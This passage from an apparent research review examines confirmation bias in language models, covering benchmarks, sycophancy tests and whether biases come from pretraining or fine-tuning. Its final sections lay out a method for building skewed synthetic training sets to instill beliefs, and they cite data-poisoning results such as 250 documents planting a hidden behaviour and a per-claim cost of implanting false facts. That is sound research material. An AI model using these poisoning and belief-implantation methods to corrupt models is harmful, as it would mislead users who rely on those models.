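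The correlation also doesn't establish whether poor testing causes failure. A failed game contributes all 45 of its tests to the ratio, while a solved game contributes only those before the first correct guess. For Qwen3-32B with thinking, about six in seven of the counted tests come from failed games. A model that is stuck on a wrong guess but must keep proposing triples may fill the remaining rounds with easy compatible ones. In that case, failure would lower the ratio, rather than a low ratio causing failure.

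Comparing solved and failed games played by the same model avoids some of this problem. This comparison excludes GPT-4o, which solved no games by testing. The ratio was higher in the solved games in six of the other ten rows and higher in the failed games in four. The link between the ratio and success is therefore much less clear within a single model than across models.

The researchers tested another explanation, that a model might succeed because its favourite guesses happen to match the hidden rules. They gave the three Qwen3 models, with thinking on, a list of candidate rules and told them that each was equally likely. Over 96 short games of four tests each, the ratio still correlated with success (0.34, p = 0.021).

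The ratios rose sharply in these games, from 0.15 in the main experiment to 0.55 for the small model, from 0.19 to 0.87 for the medium model, and from 0.14 to 1.00 for the large model. The shorter games may account for part of the increase. But the increase also suggests that these models often choose compatible tests because they have not thought of another rule, and less often because they are protecting the one they have. Helping them generate alternatives would address that.

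Even a perfect tester can have a low ratio. Suppose a model has narrowed the hidden rule down to the four rules that the triple 97, 67, 37 satisfies, and guesses "all positive". It then tests 3, 4, 6, which fits the guess.

- If the answer is yes, the rule is either "all positive" or "contains a prime". The model keeps its guess and tests 4, 6, 8, which settles the matter.
- If the answer is no, the rule is either "all prime" or "non-increasing". The model switches its guess to "non-increasing" and tests 6, 4, 2, which settles it.

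Picking out one of four equally likely rules takes at least two yes-or-no answers, so no strategy could reliably do better. Yet every test fits the current guess, so the I:C ratio is zero. Experimenters who use the ratio should therefore also report how often a test refuted the model's guess and how often the model then gave up that guess. Low rates indicate problems with seeking and accepting evidence, respectively.

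### Whether a model accepts the evidence it is given

In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) supplied the evidence instead of having the model choose it. Their benchmark tests defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds by default until an exception defeats it. For example, birds generally fly, so we conclude that a new bird probably flies, but we drop that conclusion if we learn that it is a penguin.

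The conversations use invented words such as "Kitylu" so that a model cannot answer from stored knowledge. In a simple example, the model might be told that a Kitylu is made of titanium and that things made of titanium are generally magnetic. If asked whether the Kitylu is magnetic, it should answer yes. If it is then told that the Kitylu is an exception to the rule, the correct answer becomes no. The actual test conversations have longer chains of rules, irrelevant facts and sources that contradict each other. After each new fact the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown", and an algorithm determines the correct answer.

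This format is called default reasoning. In the other format, inheritance reasoning, a property passes from a category to its subcategories unless something blocks it. The full test has 900 conversations and 18,390 questions.

To measure confirmation bias, Sadhu and colleagues took the turns at which the model's previous answer was "yes", whether or not that answer was correct. They then compared two kinds of new fact:

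bias gap = accuracy after supporting facts − accuracy after defeating facts

They tested nine models, one of them both with and without thinking. Six of the ten sets of results show the range (the gaps were calculated before rounding):

| Model | Accuracy after supporting facts (default) | Accuracy after defeating facts (default) | Gap (default) | Gap (inheritance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.970 | 0.035 | 0.935 | 0.246 |
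| GPT-5-mini | 0.871 | 0.203 | 0.668 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 0.976 | 0.307 | 0.670 | 0.295 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 0.881 | 0.873 | 0.008 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.994 | 0.907 | 0.088 | 0.249 |
| Gemma-4-MoE | 0.954 | 0.961 | −0.007 | 0.307 |

Ten sets of results, each covering two kinds of reasoning, give 20 gaps. One could not be tested because GPT-5-mini made no errors after supporting facts in inheritance reasoning. Of the other 19, 17 were statistically significant. The size of a gap is a better guide than its significance, because the significance test used only one matched pair of turns from each part of a conversation, while the gap is calculated from all the turns. One of the 17 significant gaps is 0.008, which is too small to matter, while a gap of 0.065 was not significant.

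### An exception that depended on question order

The other gap that missed significance was Gemma-4-MoE's on default reasoning. In those conversations, the model normally answers the yes-or-no question first, then says whether each new fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. When Sadhu and colleagues swapped the two questions, Gemma-4-MoE's gap rose from −0.007 to 0.259. The gap also grew in four of the other five models they retested, and barely changed in Gemma-4-31B.

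They conclude that the near-zero gap was an artefact of the question order. But the reversed order could also have created a gap, because a model that has just failed to call a fact damaging may be more likely to keep its answer. Gemma-4-MoE recognised 73% of weakening facts when the question about weakening came last and 29% when it came first. The experiment shows that the gap depends on the format, but not which format measures the bias better, so a small gap in one format does not rule out the bias.

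Answers to the extra question also help separate interpreting evidence from acting on it. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion after only 20% of them. Sadhu and colleagues describe this as knowing without revising. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since in everyday reasoning a conclusion can be weaker and still probably true, as in the worked example where odds of 9:1 fell to 9:4. Under DERELAB's rules, however, an exception defeats the conclusion completely.

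GPT-5-mini may not stick to its first answer as much as its gap suggests, either. When the correct answer changed between the start and the end of a line of questioning, it wrongly kept its first answer in only 2% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1. Perhaps it often answered "unknown" when the correct answer was "no", which would lower its accuracy without showing a bias toward "yes". A count of its wrong answers in the released data would show whether it did.

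### Confirmation bias or inertia?

A program that always repeated its previous answer would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every fact that should change "yes" to "no". Its bias gap would be 1, the maximum, even though it ignores all evidence. A program that always answered "yes" would get the same score. The gap can therefore reflect confirmation bias, a general tendency not to update, or a tendency to answer "yes".

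The results rule out the simplest versions of these explanations. GPT-5-mini's gap almost disappears on inheritance reasoning and GPT-5.1's falls by about three quarters, so neither model simply repeats itself on every task. But a weaker tendency to do so could still explain much of the gap on default reasoning.

Two changes to the analysis would help. First, it could include turns where the model has answered "no" and a new fact should restore the "yes", which Sadhu and colleagues leave out. A model biased towards "yes" should do better on these turns than on those where "yes" should become "no", while a model that is slow to revise any answer should do equally badly on both. Second, the analysis could record the model's probability for "yes" before and after each fact, starting from cases where it is uncertain, and compare the shifts in log odds to separate confirmation bias from conservatism.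 The researchers already collected such probabilities from most of the models for a different analysis.

### Why thinking helped in one test and not the other

Both tests included Qwen3-32B, and their results appear to contradict each other. Switching on the model's thinking mode cut its bias gap on default reasoning from 0.670 to 0.008. In the rule game, thinking mode raised success from 33% to 41% but lowered the I:C ratio from 0.50 to 0.14, and a lower ratio means more confirmation bias. The ratio also fell in the two smaller Qwen3 models.

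The most likely reason is that the tests measure different parts of the bias. In DERELAB, the contrary evidence is already in the prompt, and a model that reasons step by step can work out what it implies. In the rule game, contrary evidence may never appear unless the model looks for it. Careful reasoning still helps the model learn more from the answers it does get. Excluding lucky first guesses, Qwen3-32B solved 21 games with thinking and 8 without.

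The ratio may also have fallen partly because thinking reduced mistakes. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B wrote about seven tokens per turn, which left no space to check whether a triple fitted its guess. Some of its incompatible tests were probably accidents, and thinking would remove these without reducing deliberate attempts at refutation. This would also explain why Qwen3-14B without thinking had the highest ratio but made so few discoveries. To find out, an experimenter could ask the model to predict the answer to each test from its guess, and count a test as an attempt at refutation only if the model predicted "no".

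A second game in Jhaveri and colleagues' study gives a less uniform picture. It comes from research on children, and the player has to find out which objects switch on a machine, and whether it takes any, all or exactly one of them. These are the results for the same three models:

| Model | Success, thinking off → on | I:C, thinking off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11% → 32% | 0.36 → 0.44 |
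| Qwen3-14B | 25% → 50% | 0.55 → 0.34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% → 57% | 1.00 → 0.54 |

Here thinking raised the ratio in one model and lowered it in two, and the largest model did slightly worse with thinking. So thinking has no consistent effect on how these models look for evidence.

The finding that thinking suppresses bias in DERELAB is also narrow, because it rests on Qwen3-32B alone. GPT-5-mini, another reasoning model, had a gap of 0.668 on default reasoning. Kraishan's paired prompts likewise gave no good evidence that longer reasoning reduces bias.

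Which test matters more depends on how people will use the model. An agent that runs its own experiments or searches must choose evidence well, and a good DERELAB score gives little assurance that it will. A model that summarises documents chosen by someone else mainly needs to accept what they show. In both tests, though, the model forms its view during the conversation. A view learned from thousands of training documents may be harder to change, and needs separate experiments.

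### Agreement with the user's view

The prompts of Adas and colleagues measure sycophancy, because they test whether a model's answers favour the user's view. After the user states an opinion, the model is asked in one version of the prompt whether that opinion is true, and in another whether the opposite is true. A "yes" to the first question or a "no" to the second counts as agreement. A model that ignores the user gives the same verdict whichever opinion the user states, so both its answers agree with a user who shares that verdict, and neither agrees with a user who states the opposite opinion. Its agreement rate over the whole set is therefore 50%. The design also cancels out any general preference for "yes" or "no".

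Six models each answered 160 prompts on ten topics, ten times per prompt. When the prompt only stated an opinion, agreement ranged from 43% to 57% across topics. When the prompt included an instruction to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the user's view, the models followed it 63% to 84% of the time. Medium and high reasoning settings gave nearly identical results.

The effect of a stated opinion was small. It was statistically significant in four topics: climate change, freedom of speech, LGBT rights and the Second World War. But the test for each topic treats 480 answers to only eight prompts as independent, which overstates the certainty. The method can also hide an effect, because it counts an answer that takes no side as a failure to agree. For example, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the user in 50.3% of its answers, disagreed in 42.1% and took no side in the rest, so it agreed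 in 54% of the answers that took a side.

A model that ignores the user scores 50% however strongly it holds its own view, so the score doesn't measure whether it protects that view. Following an instruction to look at one side is closer to deliberate advocacy than to confirmation bias. An experimenter would test for confirmation bias on the same topics by first asking for the model's own view, then presenting matched evidence for or against it in a fresh conversation, with no sign of what the user thinks.

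## Tracing a bias to the stage of training that produced it

A bias in a finished chatbot may come from the base model, from the training that followed, or from chance, in which case retraining with another random seed might not reproduce it. Outsiders can rarely check this in commercial models. But many open models come with their base versions, and a few with their fine-tuning data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training). Researchers have used these to compare models that differ in only one respect. Some comparisons suggest that cognitive biases come from fine-tuning and others that they come from pretraining, largely because the comparisons measure different things.

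### Before and after instruction tuning

The simplest comparison is between a base model and its fine-tuned version. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for belief bias and two biases in choice, the decoy effect and the certainty effect. In the decoy effect, adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes people favour the option that beats it. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure things. People tend to choose a 20% chance of $4,000 over a 25% chance of $3,000, but a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000. The second choice multiplies both probabilities by four, so people should choose the same sum both times, whatever the two sums are worth to them. Switching is therefore an error, though a cautious person can consistently choose the $3,000.

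The bias score here is the share of treatment prompts on which the model picks a target option, minus the share of control prompts on which it does so. The table gives the score before and after fine-tuning:

| Bias | GPT-3 | T5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy favours the dearer option | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy favours the cheaper option | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |
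| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |

Fourteen of the fifteen scores rose, though not all the increases were statistically significant. The final version in the GPT-3 column had also been trained on human feedback. It scored 0.67 on the certainty effect, compared with 0.24 for an earlier version without that training, so feedback training may have added to the bias. OpenAI did not publish exactly what else changed between the two versions.

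A base model can also score low because it is not doing the task. The base GPT-3 nearly always chose the last option. A model that always did this would pick the target in half the control prompts, which have two options, and in a third of the treatment prompts, which have three. Its score would be 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17, almost exactly what GPT-3 got. The rise in GPT-3's decoy scores after fine-tuning therefore came at least partly from the model no longer choosing by position. On the logic questions, the GPT models became more accurate and more biased at the same time. A believable conclusion can mislead a model only if the model responds at least somewhat to the argument's content.

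Mistral seems to have had the bias before fine-tuning. When the prompt began with examples of unrelated choices, such as a white or a black shirt, the base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the fine-tuned version's 0.29 without examples. The other base models' scores stayed low. A base model's answer was taken to be the option to which it gave the highest corrected probability, while fine-tuned models wrote their answers out. A small check on the fine-tuned models found that the correction made little difference, so this difference in scoring probably does not explain the whole gap between base and fine-tuned models.

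### Biases that instruction tuning reduced

Instruction tuning does not increase every bias. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual models, found that instruction-tuned models and larger models showed weaker tendencies to favour what comes first in the prompt (primacy effect), what comes last (recency effect), and the answer that is most common among the prompt's examples (majority-class effect).

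The same models became more inclined to stereotype. In one test, the prompt gives too little information to answer a question about two people, so the right answer is "unknown". The score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. For the seven-billion-parameter model, instruction tuning raised the score from 0.08 to 0.15 in English and from 0.06 to 0.22 in a Spanish version. When the English prompt contained the answer, accuracy rose from 79% to 92%.

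Both changes make sense if instruction tuning teaches a model to answer from a prompt's content instead of its layout, because position would then matter less and misleading content, such as a stereotype or a believable conclusion, would matter more. This would also explain much of the 2023 result. The claim that "instruction tuning increases bias" is therefore too broad, and experimenters should measure position effects alongside the bias they are studying.

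### Swapping the instruction data

A before-and-after comparison cannot show whether the instruction data *created* a bias or only brought out something in the base model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, addressed this by swapping the instruction data between two models, a method they call cross-tuning:

1. They chose two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose original fine-tuned versions had contrasting biases. On belief bias for valid arguments, for example, those versions scored −0.32 and 0.50.
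2. They took the instruction data behind each version. OLMo's set, Tulu-2, consists of conversations. T5's set, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers.
3. They trained each base model on each set, which gives four combinations.
4. They repeated each combination with three seeds, for a total of twelve new models.
5. They scored every model on 32 biases: the 30 in Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, the certainty effect and belief bias. The 32 scores together form the model's bias vector.
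6. They tested whether the vectors were more alike among models that shared a base model or among those that shared instruction data.

The last step used several measures, including the silhouette score. For each model, take the average distance from its vector to the others in its own group (*a*) and to those in the other group (*b*). The silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two, averaged over all models. It is 1 for tight, distant groups and about 0 when a model is no closer to its own group than to the other. Itzhak and colleagues calculated it from the 32 averages and again from 6,000 scores for individual scenarios. They also applied the detailed version to six models that other teams had built from Llama 2 and Mistral:

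| Models grouped by | OLMo and T5, 32 scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scores | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model scored highest each time, and Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. However, all the silhouette scores are low. A score of 0.104 means a model was only about a tenth closer to models with the same base than to those with the other one. Instruction data also had a small but statistically significant effect, with a score of 0.034.

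Belief bias on valid arguments gives the clearest support for their conclusion. Neither base model showed much of it before fine-tuning, with scores of 0.04 for OLMo and −0.03 for T5. After fine-tuning, all six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above it, regardless of which instruction set they were trained on. Something in the base models seems to have determined whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the score.

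### How much depends on the seed

The random seed affected bias scores more than the headline result suggests. Three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2, identical except for their seed, scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status quo bias. Three T5 models trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 on in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group. Anyone who trained just one of these models could have reported a strong bias, no bias, or the opposite bias, depending on the seed. The OLMo models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, differed by only about one percentage point between seeds, so stable accuracy does not show that a model's biases are stable.

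The published scores of the twelve models make it possible to compare the sources of variation directly. Take the squared distance of each score from the average for that bias, add these up over all 32 biases, and divide the total by source:

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Seed | 56% |
| Base model | 20% |
| Instruction data | 13% |
| Particular combination of the two | 11% |

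Given how much the seeds varied, chance alone would put about 7% in each of the last three rows. With that subtracted, the base model accounts for about twice as much variation as the instruction data. This matches the order Itzhak and colleagues found, but not their description of seed effects as small. A few volatile biases contribute much of the 56%, and averaging over three seeds reduces the seed variation but does not remove it.

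The experiment found no stable confirmation bias to trace. All twelve scores on the confirmation bias item lay between −0.12 and 0.09, and Itzhak and colleagues treat scores within 0.088 of zero as indistinguishable from no bias. The item tests only part of confirmation bias, and the origin of the rest is still unknown.

### Why "pretraining" does not mean the training text

OLMo and T5 learned from different text, but they also differ in size and design. OLMo, like most current chatbots, reads a text from left to right. T5 has an encoder that reads the whole input in both directions before another component writes the answer. Any of these differences could have separated the two groups.

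A model's design alone can create a bias. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained two kinds of model to recall the items of a list in any order. A model that processed the list strictly in order recalled the first items almost perfectly and tended to start with them, while a T5 model was about equally likely to start at any point in the list. If design determines how much the order of a list matters, it could also affect answers to the multiple-choice questions in a bias benchmark.

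The Llama 2 and Mistral comparison avoids most of this problem, because both models process text from left to right and have about seven billion parameters. But one team fine-tuned all three Mistral models and two other teams fine-tuned the Llama models, so grouping the models by base model also groups them by team and training method. The sample is also small, since six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways. Even if the split by base model fits best, that would happen by chance one time in ten, so the result cannot reach the usual 5% threshold for significance.

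The fine-tuning in the main experiment was also lighter than usual. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the base model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices may have limited how much fine-tuning could change a model, which would favour the conclusion that the base model matters most.

The retrained models achieved most of the originals' gains on MMLU, but their biases were less similar to the originals'. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.50 on belief bias for valid arguments, 0.86 on status quo bias and 0.90 on in-group bias. The T5 models retrained on the smaller Flan set averaged 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since there was only one original model, but it is large enough to suggest that heavier fine-tuning on similar data can change a model's biases substantially.

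A cleaner test would train one model architecture from scratch on different texts, then fine-tune every version identically. Itzhak and colleagues rejected this as too expensive. Experiments that alter the training text come closer to this test, usually by using smaller models or adding less text.

### Chatbot training and the preference for inaction

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, reached the opposite conclusion about two biases. In their study of moral advice, which 404 Media and PsyPost covered, models favoured inaction (omission bias) and the answer "no" more than people did. 404 Media reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required action. The models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the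 time when it required none.

Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases, as Dolan (2025) describes in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. The researchers conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models for use as chatbots.

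Centaur suggests that whether fine-tuning produces these biases depends on what the model learns from. The study compared only the finished chatbot version of Llama with the base model, so it does not show which part of chatbot training is responsible. Maier blames a reliance on people's ratings of answers, but the chatbot also learned from example conversations. The base model's lack of bias needs the same check as GPT-3's, to confirm that the model was answering the dilemmas and not choosing by position or at random.

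In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence on omission bias came from only 13 paired dilemmas and a few model families. They wrote 218 pairs and tested eight models. In one pair, a friend can kill an injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering "no" to both leaves the deer suffering in one case and dead in the other, so the two answers cannot reflect a consistent view of what is best for the deer.

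The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6% to 55%. Among the chatbot versions of Llama 3.1, it was 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter model. So even if chatbot training introduces the bias, its strength varies greatly between models from the same developer. However, "no" always means inaction in this test, so some of these answers may reflect the general lean towards "no".

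### One base model, two training recipes

The best evidence that later training can create a specific bias comes from two models with the same base. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, showed models social media posts with a profile of the poster and asked whether the posts were true. They used claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated and assigned the profiles at random. A poster's job therefore had no bearing on whether the claim was true, and a model that relied on it was making an error.

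They measured the job gap, which is how much more a model leaned towards "false" when the poster had a lower-status job, such as line cook, than a higher-status one, such as accountant. They compared each model's gap before and after post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. The unit is a transformed probability, in which 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points for claims that the model finds equally likely to be true or false.

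Two sets of developers had post-trained the same base model, Llama-3.1 70B. Meta's recipe changed the gap by −0.002, while an open recipe called Tülu-3 changed it by +0.021. A recipe based on Tülu-3 changed the gap by +0.023 on a different base model, OLMo-2 32B. The bias thus appeared on both base models with Tülu-3 or a recipe based on it, but not on Llama with Meta's recipe.

These effects are smaller than one percentage point, so AlDahoul and Zaki took several precautions that would be useful in any study of this kind:

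- They excluded models that rarely answered "true" or "false", could not tell true claims from false ones, or failed to put less trust in posters with a record of false posts. Of the 11 models and sizes tried over the whole project, five failed at least one check.
- They measured how training changed reactions to meaningless details, such as a poster's star sign or favourite colour. A change in the job gap counted only if it was larger than this drift.
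- They tested the result in OLMo-2 again on claims that they had not used to find it.

The claim that *only* Tülu-3 has this effect is less secure. The changes in the Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families were between +0.003 and +0.012, too small to count but in the same direction. Each recipe was also trained only once per base model. The drift check gives some protection against chance, but it can't replace several seeds.

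AlDahoul and Zaki also studied the internal state of OLMo-2 at four stages of training. They showed the model pairs of profiles that differed only in the job and averaged the resulting differences in its internal state. They then added this average difference to the state while the model judged other claims, to see how information about status affected its answers. In the base model, this pushed the answer slightly towards "true" for lower-status posters. After the model had trained on example conversations, it pushed the answer towards "false", and later training on preferences strengthened this effect. Simple classifiers could read the poster's job from the internal state almost perfectly at every stage, so the change was in how the model used that information.

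The practical effect was small. About 2% of paired posts received different verdicts depending on the poster's job. Overall, the base model favoured lower-status posters by 0.9 percentage points, and after training the differences roughly cancelled out. None of the seven commercial models tested in October 2026 was more suspicious of lower-status posters.

Identifying the stage that produced the bias did not show which data caused it. AlDahoul and Zaki searched the 866,138 example conversations and found no source that paired lower-status jobs with doubtful replies. They think the cause is probably spread thinly through the data. To find out, someone would have to repeat the training with the suspect data removed.

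### How the findings fit together

Cross-tuning compares fine-tuned models with each other, so it cannot detect a change they all share. If every kind of chatbot training raised omission bias by 0.3, the distances between the models' bias vectors would stay the same, and so would the silhouette scores. *Planted in Pretraining* can therefore be right that the base model best predicts how two fine-tuned models will differ, while *Instructed to Bias* is right that fine-tuning raised several biases in most of the models it tested.

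An overall pattern across 32 biases is also weak evidence about any single one. The job gap is too small to have much effect on such a pattern, yet it clearly changed with the recipe. Both swapped instruction sets consisted of example answers, with no training on human preferences, so that experiment cannot rule out preference training as a source of omission bias.

Some biases can appear before fine-tuning. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* reports preliminary evidence that models without it can already prefer an option that gave a high reward relative to its original alternatives, even when another option gives a higher reward. The base model seems to be the source of some biases and to influence how the model responds to later training, which can strengthen or reverse existing biases or add new ones. How much the base model and later training each contribute depends on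 the bias, and too few experiments have been published to estimate a general ratio.

Testing released checkpoints is the least compute-intensive way to start tracing a bias in an existing model. AlDahoul and Zaki's work took about 30 hours on high-end graphics processors, because they only had to run the models. Itzhak and colleagues' fine-tuning took five days for OLMo and ten for T5 on four older processors. If the bias first appears between two checkpoints, retraining that stage with several seeds can show whether the bias is reproducible, and swapping the data can show whether it depends on the examples. If the bias is already in the base model, neither step can show whether it came from the training text or, if so, which text.

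## Building training sets with a known degree of skew and measuring the shift

Testing released checkpoints can show that a bias is already present in the base model, but showing that the training text caused it requires changing the text and training again. The basic experiment is to build several training sets that differ only in their skew level, train copies of one model on them, and compare the copies. Most of the difficulty is in keeping everything else about the training sets the same. The six steps below use one example, the question of whether an invented steel coating called quellin slows or speeds up rusting.

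### Step 1: Choose the questions

Invented subjects give the clearest results because the model has no stored knowledge of them. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) made up 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. They then trained models on biographies that contradicted each other. Any preference the models showed came from the biographies or from tendencies learned in pretraining.

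Facts like these work well for measuring slant but poorly for measuring confirmation bias, because it is unclear how much one more biography with a different birthplace should change anyone's belief. The quellin question lets the experimenter supply evidence of known strength. Suppose a laboratory test gives the right verdict four times in five, whichever verdict is right. A result of "slower" then has a likelihood ratio of 4:1 (0.8/0.2), and a result of "faster" is equally strong the other way. The experimenter needs a few dozen such questions and should pick the favoured side of each at random, because otherwise a general lean towards good news could be mistaken for an effect of the training text.

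Real disputes are closer to what people ask about, but the model already favours one answer before the experimental training begins. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models to accept 24 false claims, ranging from plausible to absurd. On most of their measures, the probability the original model assigned to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how well the training worked. An experimenter who uses real disputes should therefore record the model's log odds on every question before training and analyse the change.

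Finding enough real text is also difficult. For *Qbias*, Haak and Schaer (2023) collected 21,747 US news articles with labels from the site AllSides: 10,273 left, 7,222 right and 4,252 centre. If every skew level must have the same number of articles, a left-skewed set can hold at most 10,273, because the 100% version uses only left-leaning articles. Any single topic has far fewer. The labels also describe whole articles, and news writers often quote people they disagree with. Haak and Schaer suspect that this is why their models learned slant best from headlines alone. An experimenter studying a specific claim would have to relabel each article by its stance on that claim.

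### Step 2: Choose the training route

Pretraining a model from scratch, with the skewed text mixed in from the start, is the most realistic method and the most expensive. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 5% of the full OLMo dataset, and reports that cost still limited the number of settings. Using very small models lowers the cost. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) used models with as few as 3.5 million parameters, which allowed four seeds for most settings. But a model that small probably cannot read a laboratory report and weigh the evidence in it, even if it acquires a slant.

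Continued pretraining is the best compromise for most purposes. Slocum and colleagues used a language model to write 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each that treated a false claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

Models trained on the documents alone tended to bring up the claim where it did not belong, such as mentioning a particular ALS drug in advice about careers in health policy. Mixing in web pages reduced this, as did starting each document with a fixed tag that the model was given as input but not trained to predict.

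This design is unrealistic in one way, because Slocum and colleagues started from a finished chat model and the false claim was the last thing it learned. In ordinary development, instruction tuning comes after the skewed text and may weaken or strengthen its effect. An experimenter with a larger budget can start from a base model and give every version the same instruction tuning afterwards.

Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs is the cheapest method. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) changed models' attitudes to a brand with only 100 pairs. However, such pairs closely resemble the test, so the model learns the answers directly and does not have to infer them from a body of text. The results are therefore much more informative about skewed instruction data than about skewed pretraining text.

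### Step 3: Set the skew levels and match the documents

Skew levels of 50, 60, 75, 90 and 100% cover the useful range. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports between 1.6 and 6.2 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, depending on the dataset. Those ratios equal skews of about 62% to 86%, so the three middle levels are roughly realistic, and 50% and 100% serve as reference points.

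The documents on each side must match in everything except the claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) offer a good template in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, although their aim was to make a model accept any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. For each claim, one language model listed 18 document types. Another wrote documents that combined these types with six registers (such as journalistic or technical), three lengths (110, 280 and 520 words) and four ways of using the claim, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing.

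The experimenter can write both sides of each combination, so that a short, casual document saying quellin slows rust has a twin saying it speeds rust up. Replacing documents with their twins changes the skew level while keeping the topic, style, length and total number of tokens almost the same. A set with 1,000 documents per question requires writing 1,000 for the favoured side and 500 for the other, because the other side never makes up more than half the set. Forty questions would need 60,000 documents, or 30 million tokens at 500 tokens each. At the prices Slocum and colleagues paid, that would cost about $120 with the more expensive model and $24 with the cheaper one.

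The documents on both sides should match in style and quality, because models do not weigh all text equally. When Li and colleagues gave each side the same number of biographies, the model preferred newspaper style to novel style 64% of the time, and correct spelling to misspelling 60% of the time. If the pro-quellin documents were better written, even the 50% set would be skewed towards quellin. In another experiment, the model learned to prefer claims from an invented newspaper that usually agreed with the majority, even about people on whom the documents were evenly split. Named sources should therefore appear equally often on both sides.

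*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) sets the dose in tokens, so longer documents cannot distort the share, and processes the zero-dose set in the same way as the others. Both practices are worth copying. But it adds the altered documents to the clean ones, so the total amount of text grows with the dose. Swapping clean documents for their altered twins avoids this growth.

### Share versus number of documents

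"90% skew" can mean 9 documents against 1 or 9,000 against 1,000, and these may have different effects. Varying the share while keeping the total fixed also changes the number of documents on each side. To separate the two, an experimenter needs at least two totals (favoured/opposing documents per question):

| Total per question | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100/100 | 150/50 | 180/20 |
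| 1,000 | 500/500 | 750/250 | 900/100 |

The share of documents favoring one side varies along each row, and the total number of documents varies down each column. The 50% set with 200 documents and the 90% set with 1,000 both contain 100 opposing documents. If a model's resistance to the other side depends on whether it has seen enough of that side, models trained on these two sets should be closer in resistance than the shares suggest. Adding unrelated web text to the smaller sets can keep training length equal across models.

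The number of skewed examples can make a large difference even when the degree of skew is fixed. Liao and colleagues varied the number of pairs about a brand while keeping every answer negative, so the skew level was always 100%. With 25, 50, 100 and 200 pairs, one of their models gave negative answers 31%, 59%, 85% and 88% of the time. More pairs also meant more training steps, which may explain part of the rise. Slocum and colleagues found that it typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to instill a false claim in a model.

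In one case, the share of malicious documents in the whole corpus hardly mattered. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 such documents had similar effects on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. But those documents planted a hidden behaviour that nothing else in the corpus contradicted. On a disputed question, the model also trains on documents that support the other side, so each side's share of the documents on that question may well matter more.

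### Step 4: Add the controls

An untouched copy of the model provides a baseline, but comparing against it cannot separate the effect of skewed data from the effect of further training on any data, which can be considerable. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a popular questionnaire about political views, but that the political content of the training data made no distinct difference. A researcher who had trained only on political texts might have wrongly attributed the change to their political content.

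The second control is therefore a model trained on neutral text about the same subjects. For quellin, these documents could describe its colour, its price and how factories apply it, without mentioning rust. Comparing this model with the 50% model shows whether training on a balanced argument has an effect of its own.

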